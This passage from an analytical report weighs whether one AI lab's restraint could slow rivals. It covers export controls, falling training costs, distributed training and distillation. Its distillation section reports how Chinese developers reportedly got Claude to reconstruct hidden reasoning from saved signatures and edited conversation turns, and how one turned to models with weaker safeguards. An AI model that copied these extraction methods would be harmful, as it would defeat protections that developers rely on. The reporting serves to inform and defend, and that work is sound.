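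These figures probably understate the gap between the labs' best models, because they compare only released models and US labs had stronger unreleased ones during 2026. US labs also tend to test for longer before a release, which might add another month to the gap.

### How much of the lag comes from the controls

The controls began in October 2022 and the index comparison starts in 2023, so there is no good baseline from before the controls. The lag has not grown steadily as BIS added restrictions, though smuggling and rental weakened many of those restrictions.

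Training compute gives some idea of how large an effect to expect. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train and, much less confidently, that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 16 times as much. The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, so a 16-fold difference equals roughly two years of growth. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking was only about seven months behind the US frontier.

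Chinese developers must therefore be making up for much of their chip shortage in other ways. Following is easier than leading because the leader has already shown which methods work, and distillation and more efficient methods also help. The seven-month lag remains after all of this, so it doesn't measure the effect of the chip shortage alone.

Export controls are only one cause of China's chip shortage. The country's leading AI companies earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, and couldn't pay for as many chips even if the US sold them all they wanted. A company like Alibaba could easily afford a single training run with GPT-5's estimated compute, though, which would cost about $125 million at $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilization.

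China's loss of talent is partly a separate cause and partly a result of the chip shortage. Wang writes that Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher salaries, talented colleagues, and much more compute. Better access to chips might keep some of them in China.

The November rule should give clearer evidence, because it targets one source of compute at a known date. If all rented chips disappeared, China would lose about 37% of the 2.7 million H100-equivalents in the table. If its remaining capacity then grew as fast as world capacity has been growing, about 2.5-fold a year, China would make up that loss in six months. The growth the rule prevents matters more, because the projection relayed by ServerNews before the rule put rented compute alone at 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, more than the table's current total.

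This evidence suggests that the controls account for a substantial part of the lag, probably months, but that Chinese labs would still be somewhat behind without them. Consistent with this, Moonshot expects that losing only its overseas chips would add at least six months to each major release.

### The case for the controls and the case against

Supporters can argue that the controls keep the most important decisions among a few American companies. Those companies answer to one government, and their leaders know each other. If Chinese developers had as many chips as OpenAI, an agreement to slow down would need several more members, including some in a country with little reason to trust the US government.

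Critics reply that a ban on chips only delays China and encourages it to end its dependence on them. Nvidia's 90% market share left Huawei little room before the controls, and the ban gave Huawei a large protected market. Huawei has since brought forward its plans for new chips. But the restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how many it can produce. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up with Nvidia. During the period when a US lab would be deciding whether to hold back, the controls seem to constrain Chinese chipmaking more than they help it.

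The argument about efficiency is stronger. A developer with few chips has a strong reason to get more out of each one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of such constraints. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design allows it to match models three or four times that size. Chip controls can't take better methods away, and Chinese developers could combine those methods with more chips if they get them later. But American labs want efficiency too, so it's unclear how much the controls have sped up these improvements.

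For anyone who wants a slowdown, the most worrying objection to the controls is their effect on cooperation. An agreement to stop at current levels would keep Chinese developers in second place, and a government that sees the chip rules as an attempt to hold it back is unlikely to accept that. But the controls also give the United States something to offer. The exchange of the Affiliates Rule for rare earths shows that both governments will trade restrictions when they want something badly enough. Trading chips for verified limits on training would be much harder, since each government would want the other to deliver first.

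### One US lab, or all of them

If every US lab held back, Chinese developers would be the main rivals left, and their lag would determine how long the restraint could last. Let L be the lag, g the past speed of the US frontier, c the speed of the Chinese frontier and s the slower speed that US labs agree on. The time until a Chinese model draws level is

$$T = \frac{L \times g}{c - s}$$

The table uses 14 index points a year for g, and takes the shortest, average and longest lags that Epoch AI found.

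| Lag | US labs stop, China gains 14 a year | US labs stop, China gains 7 a year | US labs gain 6 a year, China gains 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 25 months |

The middle case approximates what would happen if other Chinese developers expected the same delay as Moonshot and each release still brought the same gain. A longer interval would probably allow a larger gain, so halving China's speed probably underestimates its progress. The combination missing from the table, with US labs gaining 6 points a year and China 7, would take more than four years even with the shortest lag. A lasting reduction in Chinese speed would therefore help far more than a few extra months of lead.

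Actual trends give a similar estimate. If all US labs had stopped when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the trend for Chinese models would have reached that model's level about 11 months later (with a range of roughly nine to 14 months). This assumes that Chinese developers would have kept up their pace without new American models to learn from. US labs would probably resume before a Chinese lab caught up, so the pause would be shorter than this.

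A single US lab has much less time. OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place on the index in October 2026. If one of them had then limited itself to gaining 2 points every four months while the other kept gaining 5, the other would have exceeded the cap with its next release. With the average lag, a Chinese developer would need about a year to draw level. Tighter rules on China would not change when the US rival exceeds the cap, because both US companies can buy as many chips as they can pay for and their suppliers can deliver.

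The new rule may even strengthen the closest rivals of a lab that shows restraint alone. Data centers in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November, according to The Business Times. Falling AI shares and worries about demand could also have lowered the price. But other companies will soon rent the chips that Moonshot no longer can, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are among those best able to pay for them.

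## Do falling training costs undermine a restrained lab's leverage?

Chips get cheaper every year, and developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. Many more companies will therefore be able to afford a training run that only a handful can afford today. This appears to weaken the leverage of a lab that holds back, because that leverage depends on having few capable rivals.

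However, a rival has to go well past the frontier to break the lab's cap. As costs fall, more developers can reach today's best level, but they can take the next step beyond it only if the frontier stops rising in the meantime. While the leaders keep improving, a small developer that reaches the 2026 frontier in 2028 is still two years behind. But successful restraint would stop the frontier from rising, or at least slow it down.

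### Wider access and better performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate these effects with a simple model. A developer spends an amount of money i on training. Chips turn the money into operations, and training methods turn the operations into performance p:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $f_h$ gives the number of operations the money buys, and $f_a$ gives the performance those operations produce. Both functions improve over time.

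One result is an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less each year. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Another is a performance effect, in which a given budget pays for a better model each year. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already drawn the same distinction for training data.

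Falling training costs make every developer's budget go further, so the company with the largest budget stays ahead and reaches each new capability first. Pilz and colleagues expect this to continue unless performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget now improves them very little. Where there is no ceiling, the leaders' advantage has tended to grow, since they have raised their spending faster than everyone else and kept some methods secret.

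The model assumes that the biggest spender uses its advantage. A restrained lab gives up the performance effect by not training the better model its budget would allow, but the access effect still reduces the compute other developers need to catch up. Large developers start much closer to the frontier, so they remain the most likely to exceed the cap. Small developers begin to matter after years of restraint, and sooner if the compute requirement falls faster.

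### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that lower the training compute needed for a given capability. The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given pretraining result halved about every eight months, or fell roughly 3-fold a year. The study leaves out post-training and ends before the first reasoning models, so it is mainly useful as history.

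Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead. They developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, chosen so that the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

The S-shaped function σ keeps the score between 0 and 100%, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With 179 models on one scale, the researchers could compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same capability. Their main estimate is that the compute needed falls 6-fold a year, but the estimate ranges from 2-fold to 50-fold depending on which family of models they use to measure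 how much capability extra compute adds.

Scher's 2025 estimate is higher. For each level of capability, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute at the time and measured how steeply the line fell. The median fall across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold, the top of the range that *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) uses.

This method is simple but fragile, because each line goes through only a few models. One of Scher's lines implies that the compute requirement falls 30,000-fold a year. In a survey of the evidence, Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute and came out about a month later. At that rate, the requirement would fall more than 200 million-fold a year, which is even less plausible. More likely, xAI used a lot of compute inefficiently.

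Critics suspected that two other wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for Scher's result. They were mostly wrong, since removing both models lowers the average to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold. A stronger objection is that developers may tune newer models to the tests or accidentally train them on the answers. Reasoning models also do some of their computation when answering, which moves part of the cost from training to use.

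| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, median across levels | 16-fold | – |
| Scher, overall judgment | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Some of the statistical estimates assume that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. Correcting for this could make estimated progress as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's best guess also includes post-training, for which there is hardly any public data. A central figure of 10-fold is reasonable, with 3-fold and 60-fold as the low and high cases, but a true value outside that range would not be surprising.

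### The falling price of using a model

Another widely quoted figure comes from Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), which found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. As TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) explains, this is the cost of running a finished model on the benchmark's questions. It doesn't include training.

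*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, 750 times cheaper.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes about 3-fold of it to better algorithms. It estimates this share by looking only at open models, to exclude the effect of competition on prices, and removing the effect of cheaper chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this 3-fold fall comes mostly from small models that learn from larger ones. If so, the price of using a given capability falls quickly only because someone has already paid to train a better model.

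Some of the savings on inference carry over to training, because much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. But a developer trying to surpass the frontier has to run a frontier-sized model during training, and that doesn't get cheaper just because a small model can now pass last year's benchmarks.

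### How long a small developer needs

Based on Epoch AI's rough estimate, a final training run with a hundredth of the compute used for a frontier model like GPT-5 would cost a little over $1 million. Many companies could pay for that, although experiments and failed runs would cost more.

If the compute requirement falls g-fold a year and the developer's own training compute grows b-fold, it reaches today's level after

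$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln (g \times b)} \text{ years}$$

With fixed compute, b is 1, and the developer needs 4.2 years at 3-fold, 2 years at 10-fold or 1.1 years at 60-fold. If its compute triples every year, it needs 2.1, 1.4 or 0.9 years. (A fixed budget in dollars is slightly better than fixed compute, because chips also get cheaper. At 3-fold, this shortens 4.2 years to 3.4.)

These are the times to reach today's level. If the leaders carry on, the developer also has to make up for everything they gain while it is catching up. It helps to think in terms of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the savings from better methods. If the effective compute behind the frontier model grows h-fold a year, the time becomes

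$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln (g \times b / h)} \text{ years}$$

The table assumes a developer whose compute triples every year. At full speed, the compute in the leaders' training runs grows fourfold a year, on top of the savings from better methods, and the frontier gains 14 index points a year. The slow frontier gains 6 points a year, like Lab A in the worked example, which requires 6/14 as much growth in the logarithm of effective compute.

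| Yearly fall in required compute | Frontier stopped | Frontier gains 6 points a year | Frontier at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.1 years | Never |
| 10-fold | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | Never |
| 60-fold | 0.9 years | 1.6 years | Never |

If the leaders continue at full speed, the developer falls further behind however fast methods improve, because the leaders benefit from the same methods and their compute grows faster. In three years, the developer's compute falls from 1% of theirs to less than half a percent. A restrained lab that advances in slow steps has nearly twice as long before the developer catches up as one that stops completely. Small developers usually can't triple their compute every year for long. If the developer's compute stayed fixed and training costs fell 10-fold a year, it would need more than six years to catch up with the slowly advancing frontier.

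Once a developer has caught up with a stopped frontier, breaking a 2-point cap would take only about two more months on the same assumptions.

The first formula also gives the rough order in which developers would reach a frontier that had stopped advancing. The table assumes that OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025 set the frontier, that every developer puts the same share of its compute into training, and that nobody adds chips.

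| Developer | Compute relative to OpenAI's | 3-fold | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 36% | 11 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| A Chinese developer with 270,000 H100-equivalents | 16% | 20 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| Reflection AI | 3% | 40 months | 19 months | 11 months |
| The developer in the example | 1% | 50 months | 24 months | 13 months |

If training costs fall at the 10-fold rate, a six-month pause brings in only companies that were already among the five largest, while a two-year pause could bring in companies that few people have heard of. The table considers only compute, so it overstates the prospects of followers like SpaceXAI that have plenty of chips but no leading model.

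A long stop would also probably shorten the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a leader's model and its spread to other developers. Pilz and colleagues point out that this time is valuable because governments and companies can use it to prepare defenses. If the frontier stopped for two years, many developers would be at nearly the same level, and the rest could probably soon reproduce whatever the first to move ahead discovered.

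These times may well be too short, because measured progress includes distillation, which lets a small model match a larger one with far less compute. Epoch AI notes that distillation doesn't let a developer reach capabilities that no existing model has. A developer could therefore progress at 10-fold a year while catching up to the frontier, then slow down just as it is about to move ahead.

### Do large developers gain more from better methods?

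The calculation also assumes that a new method reduces every developer's compute needs by the same proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important methods save a much larger proportion of compute in large training runs than in small ones.

Researchers started with a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, removed individual improvements, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same result. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from switching from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a 21.7-fold saving, but the actual combined saving was 7.9-fold.

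They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the curves to the compute of 2023 models gives a 352-fold advantage. A 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data gives a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Together, these two changes account for 88% (on a logarithmic scale) of the progress the researchers could explain. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, progress since 2012 may have been only about 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips.

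The main weakness is that the experiments were small. None used more than about 10¹⁸ operations, so the researchers had to extrapolate by a factor of roughly 100,000. They didn't test better data or post-training, and their analysis ends in 2023. Epoch AI doubts that a few scale-dependent methods explain everything, because models improved in the year before its survey without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data more likely explains those gains.

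The result still matters for a follower with fixed compute. Everyone already uses Transformers, so nobody can gain by switching to them. Part of the apparently steady progress in methods came from using one good method in ever larger runs, which increased its benefit. A developer that can't make its runs larger gets none of that increase and has to rely on new ideas and better data.

The curves in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* imply that efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have improved only 155-fold had every run stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. In that case, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. At the slower rate, the developer with a hundredth of the frontier's compute would need about seven years to reach today's level, compared with about four at the faster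 one. Even the slower rate is mostly due to the Transformer.

Forethought adds that two studies of the mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of a model for each piece of text, found larger savings at larger scales. There is some evidence that reinforcement learning also saves more at larger scales, since small models succeed too rarely on hard tasks to learn much from them. But Forethought warns against assuming that the next set of methods will resemble the last.

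*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the choice of good settings for it, improvements to the basic learning method since 2018 add up to less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. Its author claims no expertise in training language models but checks the estimate against a real case. A program called nanochat matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 for $73, while the original cost about $43,000. The essay splits the 600-fold saving roughly as follows:

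$$600 = 6 \text{ (chips)} \times 5 \text{ (learning methods)} \times 2.5 \text{ (engineering)} \times 8 \text{ (data)}$$

Without the gains from better chips, that is a 100-fold reduction in seven years, which is the gap the small developer needs to close. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the slow pace fits the idea that large training runs benefit more.

### How much depends on secret methods?

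Some developers also get much more out of the same compute than others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to split each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into the effects of compute, release date, developer, and everything else.

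Progress that all developers shared cut the compute requirement 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3-fold a year if that took about 20 months. Differences between developers were larger, with some up to 61 times as efficient as others. Microsoft was near the top, while DeepSeek was, surprisingly, only 2.3 times as efficient as a typical small developer.

For the best models, however, these advantages mattered little. Compute explained 80 to 90% of their performance, and the amount used to train the top model had grown nearly 5,000-fold. Better methods had their largest effect on less capable models. The smallest training run with which a major developer reached a fixed, modest score shrank 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included. These findings strongly support distinguishing access to old capabilities from the ability to advance the frontier.

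It also suggests that a small, clever company is unlikely to exceed a leader's cap. Microsoft's high efficiency, for example, probably comes largely from its small Phi models, which relied heavily on synthetic data. A company with both unusually good methods and a lot of compute is a much more serious rival.

Luck may also matter, because efficiency varies widely even among models from the same developer and period. Those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If the spread is symmetric, about one model in ten is at least six times as efficient as the typical one. When efficiency improves 10-fold a year, a sixfold gain equals more than nine months of progress, so a follower that makes several attempts could catch up well before the formula predicts. Some of the spread probably comes from models specialized for certain subjects, and that part would matter less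 for general capability.

The data ends in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new. OpenAI's later gains from post-training and Anthropic's lead on a smaller compute budget suggest that compute alone may explain less of frontier performance now.

### Will small developers catch up anyway?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that large developers will eventually lose most of their advantage, even if their spending keeps growing, because compute has diminishing returns. They measure a model by its loss, or average error in predicting text, which falls toward a floor as compute grows.

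They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending about 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from cheaper chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold). The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the large one's about 14-fold. The difference in loss after t years is

$$\Delta L = A\,(3.9^t C_0)^{-0.155} - A\,(14^t C_0)^{-0.155}$$

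where C₀ is the effective compute they both start with and A is a constant. The difference peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks toward zero, because both models approach the same floor. The date of the peak depends on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, it comes after nine or ten years.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that the best models available at a fixed usage price were catching up with the best models overall. But for training, where they used model size as a rough proxy for compute, the gap was constant or growing. They also doubt that the argument applies to reinforcement learning, because a model that learns from its own attempts isn't limited to predicting human text.

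The answer depends on the measure, according to a sequel by some of the same researchers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that any measure with an upper limit, such as a test with a maximum score of 100%, eventually converges, however much faster the leader's compute grows. If a measure has no limit, the gap can last forever or keep growing. The dividing line is a measure that grows extremely slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

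Suppose the leader's model makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a task and the follower's on 2%. The researchers estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. The two models' success rates on a single step, 99% and 98%, are almost the same, but if one mistake ruins the task, the leader's model completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and the follower's only 13%. The leader's model has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, while the follower's has the same chance at only 34 steps. If both error rates fall by the same proportion, the ratio between these lengths stays at about two to one, so the difference in steps grows even as the single-step success rates converge.

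The Epoch Capabilities Index has no upper limit, and its scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. On this scale, a leader whose compute grows faster keeps extending its lead, so the "meek models" argument gives no reason to expect small developers to break a cap in index points while the leaders continue at full speed. If the frontier stops, any developer whose effective compute keeps growing will eventually pass it, regardless of the measure. But a restrained lab that tracks rivals with percentage scores may think they have nearly caught up when they still need many times more compute.

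Some dangers, though, require only a fixed level of capability. Once a model can run a phishing campaign without help, further improvement may add little to the harm. As training gets cheaper, small developers will reach that level whether or not the leader holds back. Restraint at the frontier then provides time to prepare. Fogelson and colleagues similarly say that limiting a country's access to chips delays capabilities of this kind.

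### Training across many sites

Until recently, a developer needed its chips in a single data center to train a large model. Developers usually train several copies of the model on different data and regularly combine what the copies have learned. This requires exchanging a huge amount of information, so the chips needed very fast connections.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe newer methods that let copies of a model train for longer between exchanges, which can reduce communication by a factor of about 500. They use "distributed training" to mean one company training a model across several of its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. In decentralized training, many separate owners contribute chips over the internet. This was still at a much smaller scale in 2025, with models of around 10 billion parameters that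 performed worse than others of their size. The startups working on it had raised about $145 million in total, slightly less than Reflection AI agreed to pay SpaceX for one month of compute.

These methods remove the need for one enormous cluster, but they don't reduce the total compute a model needs. Rahman (2026) shows in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that spreading a run over many sites with slow connections takes more compute, partly because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. A developer with a hundredth of the frontier's compute therefore can't close that gap by connecting its sites.

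Distributed training may help the largest companies most. They own many data centers, and one of their main problems is finding enough electricity in a single place. If they can combine several sites, their biggest runs can keep growing. Kryś and colleagues expect the hyperscalers to stay ahead for this reason, and because they can quickly adopt any good idea from decentralized training. Distributed training would then make it easier for a restrained lab's existing rivals, such as Google, to assemble a very large run at short notice, but would add few new rivals.

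### Limits that lose their force

The European Union's AI Act places additional requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a California law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶. These thresholds stay fixed while the capability that a developer can reach below them rises. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years if the compute required falls 3-fold a year, one year if it falls 10-fold, or seven months if it falls 60-fold.

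According to Barnett, a government that wanted to stop dangerous training altogether would have to keep lowering its compute limit and monitoring smaller clusters as training costs fell. If a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model, compute limits would stop working. Barnett therefore thinks that a lasting halt would also need restrictions on some AI research, which would be much harder to enforce.

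If Forethought is right about scale-dependent methods, a limit on every lab's largest training runs would hold for longer than this, because it would also slow the progress that erodes it, and there would be less need to restrict research. But if only one lab keeps its runs small, its rivals still benefit from larger ones and can discover methods that work only at that scale.

A lab that defines its own restraint in terms of compute has the same problem as the laws. Suppose Lab A promises never to use more training compute than it does now, while the frontier gains its usual 14 points a year from better methods and a fourfold growth in compute. If methods improve 10-fold a year, Lab A would still gain almost 9 points a year, well above the 6 that its cap allows. If they improve 3-fold, it would gain about 6. The lab can't know in advance which rate will apply, so it would have to test its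 models during training and be willing to stop early.

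## Does a leader that holds back also slow its followers?

Followers learn a lot from the leading lab, including which ideas are worth spending money on. Researchers call this spread of knowledge diffusion. The worked example left it out by giving each rival a fixed speed, regardless of what the leader did. If a follower gets most of its progress through diffusion, a leader that slows down also slows the follower, and the leader has more influence than a count of chips suggests.

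### How followers learn from a leader

Publication is the most open way for a leader's work to reach its followers. Google researchers described the Transformer in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used the design to overtake Google, as Arbel and Tokson recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). Releasing a model's parameters also helps other labs. DeepSeek built small versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had trained R1.

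Researchers also take what they know to new employers. Amodei ran research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and the two companies now compete for first place on the capabilities index. Hiring researchers doesn't always make a company this competitive, as Meta's expensive recruitment in 2025 showed.

Competitors can use a lab's product to build their own. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had Claude launch and monitor its training runs, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A leader that stops improving its models doesn't take this help away, because the existing models still work.

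Sometimes a follower only needs to know that a method works. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1, but the release showed that long reasoning improved results, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. Arbel and Tokson consider this the most significant case of diffusion. The timing doesn't prove that o1 caused R1, since researchers had suspected for years that the approach would work and DeepSeek may already have been trying it. Still, a lab can commit its chips to a method with much less risk once another lab has succeeded with it.

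The channel with the most evidence, and the most argument, is the leader's outputs.

### What distillation can transfer

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the responses. In the simplest version, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is the teacher's response, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the student gives that response. The student learns to imitate the teacher, so this training alone gives it little reason to become better than the teacher.

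The most useful responses include the reasoning the teacher produces before it answers. Anthropic shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning and a "signature" that its own systems can use to look up the full version. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures and, in new sessions, got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning.

A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers. A student that learns from its own graded attempts can in principle go beyond its teacher, but generating those attempts takes a lot of the follower's compute.

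A student model can learn things well beyond the subjects of the prompts. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. The teacher's safeguards don't transfer, so a follower can come close to the leader's capabilities without those safeguards or the leader's experience of handling such a model.

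Distillation is limited to what existing models can do, and it also requires access to the teacher model. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which it has not opened to the general public.

### The dispute over Chinese models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A follower can therefore start learning from a leader's latest model within a day of its release.

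By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers. It gave recent counts for five of them.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

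These counts are a poor guide to how much each company gained. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but nobody outside the company knows how many.

The US government and OpenAI made similar accusations. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

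In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese developers' strategy rather than a supplement to their own work. Some of the advisory's details don't fit this claim. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out after mid-2025, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in July, so that data could have affected only the last weeks of K3's training.

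DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. In July, several researchers pointed to a lack of evidence that Moonshot distilled K3, and some drew attention to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September, China's Commerce Ministry called the US claims groundless, described distillation as a common practice that American companies use too, and threatened to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's complaint beside the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay authors who had accused it of downloading pirated books.

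Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in portraying their progress as copied. But its evidence of large-scale copying is detailed and includes account records, payment patterns and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. The evidence on how much of any Chinese model's capability came from copying is much weaker.

### Did the countermeasures work?

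In 2026, Anthropic improved the software that detects distillation, began asking suspicious users to verify their identity, and made Claude's hidden reasoning harder to extract. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies share information about attackers and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. TechRadar reported that the State Department had asked diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese labs much.

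Companies that were blocked from one set of accounts or one model often switched to another. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to a second group. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another US lab's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection.

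The one sign that the measures slowed a follower is the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which a single unnamed source blamed partly on them.

Z.ai's switch suggests that one lab holding back alone may not slow its followers much. If Anthropic stopped releasing better models, Chinese developers could still learn from OpenAI's and Google's. A single lab's restraint reduces diffusion only to the extent that followers can learn something from its models that they can't learn from any other available model.

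### A model of a paused leader

The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* puts diffusion into a mathematical model. The paper is mainly about two countries that agree to pause, after which the leader stays paused while the follower secretly continues. Secrecy affects when the leader responds but not how fast the follower advances, so the same equations describe a leader that pauses alone. They are

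$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2}$$

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a\,e^{\gamma t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta\,\max(F - F_B,\,0)$$

The first equation gives the leader's speed and the second the follower's. Time t is in months.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main case |
|---|---|---|
| F | Leader's capability, from 0 (AI automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI surpasses human scientists in every field) | 0 at the start |
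| $F_B$ | Follower's capability on the same scale | –0.058 at the start, a lag of six months |
| K | Leader's compute | Doubles every six months |
| x | Share of that compute used for capability research | 50% at full speed, 0 in a pause |
| φ | Productivity of research at a given capability | Rises tenfold between 0 and 1 |
| a | Speed of the follower's own research at capability 0 | 0.0016 a month at the start |
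| γ | Growth rate of the follower's research capacity | Doubles every year |
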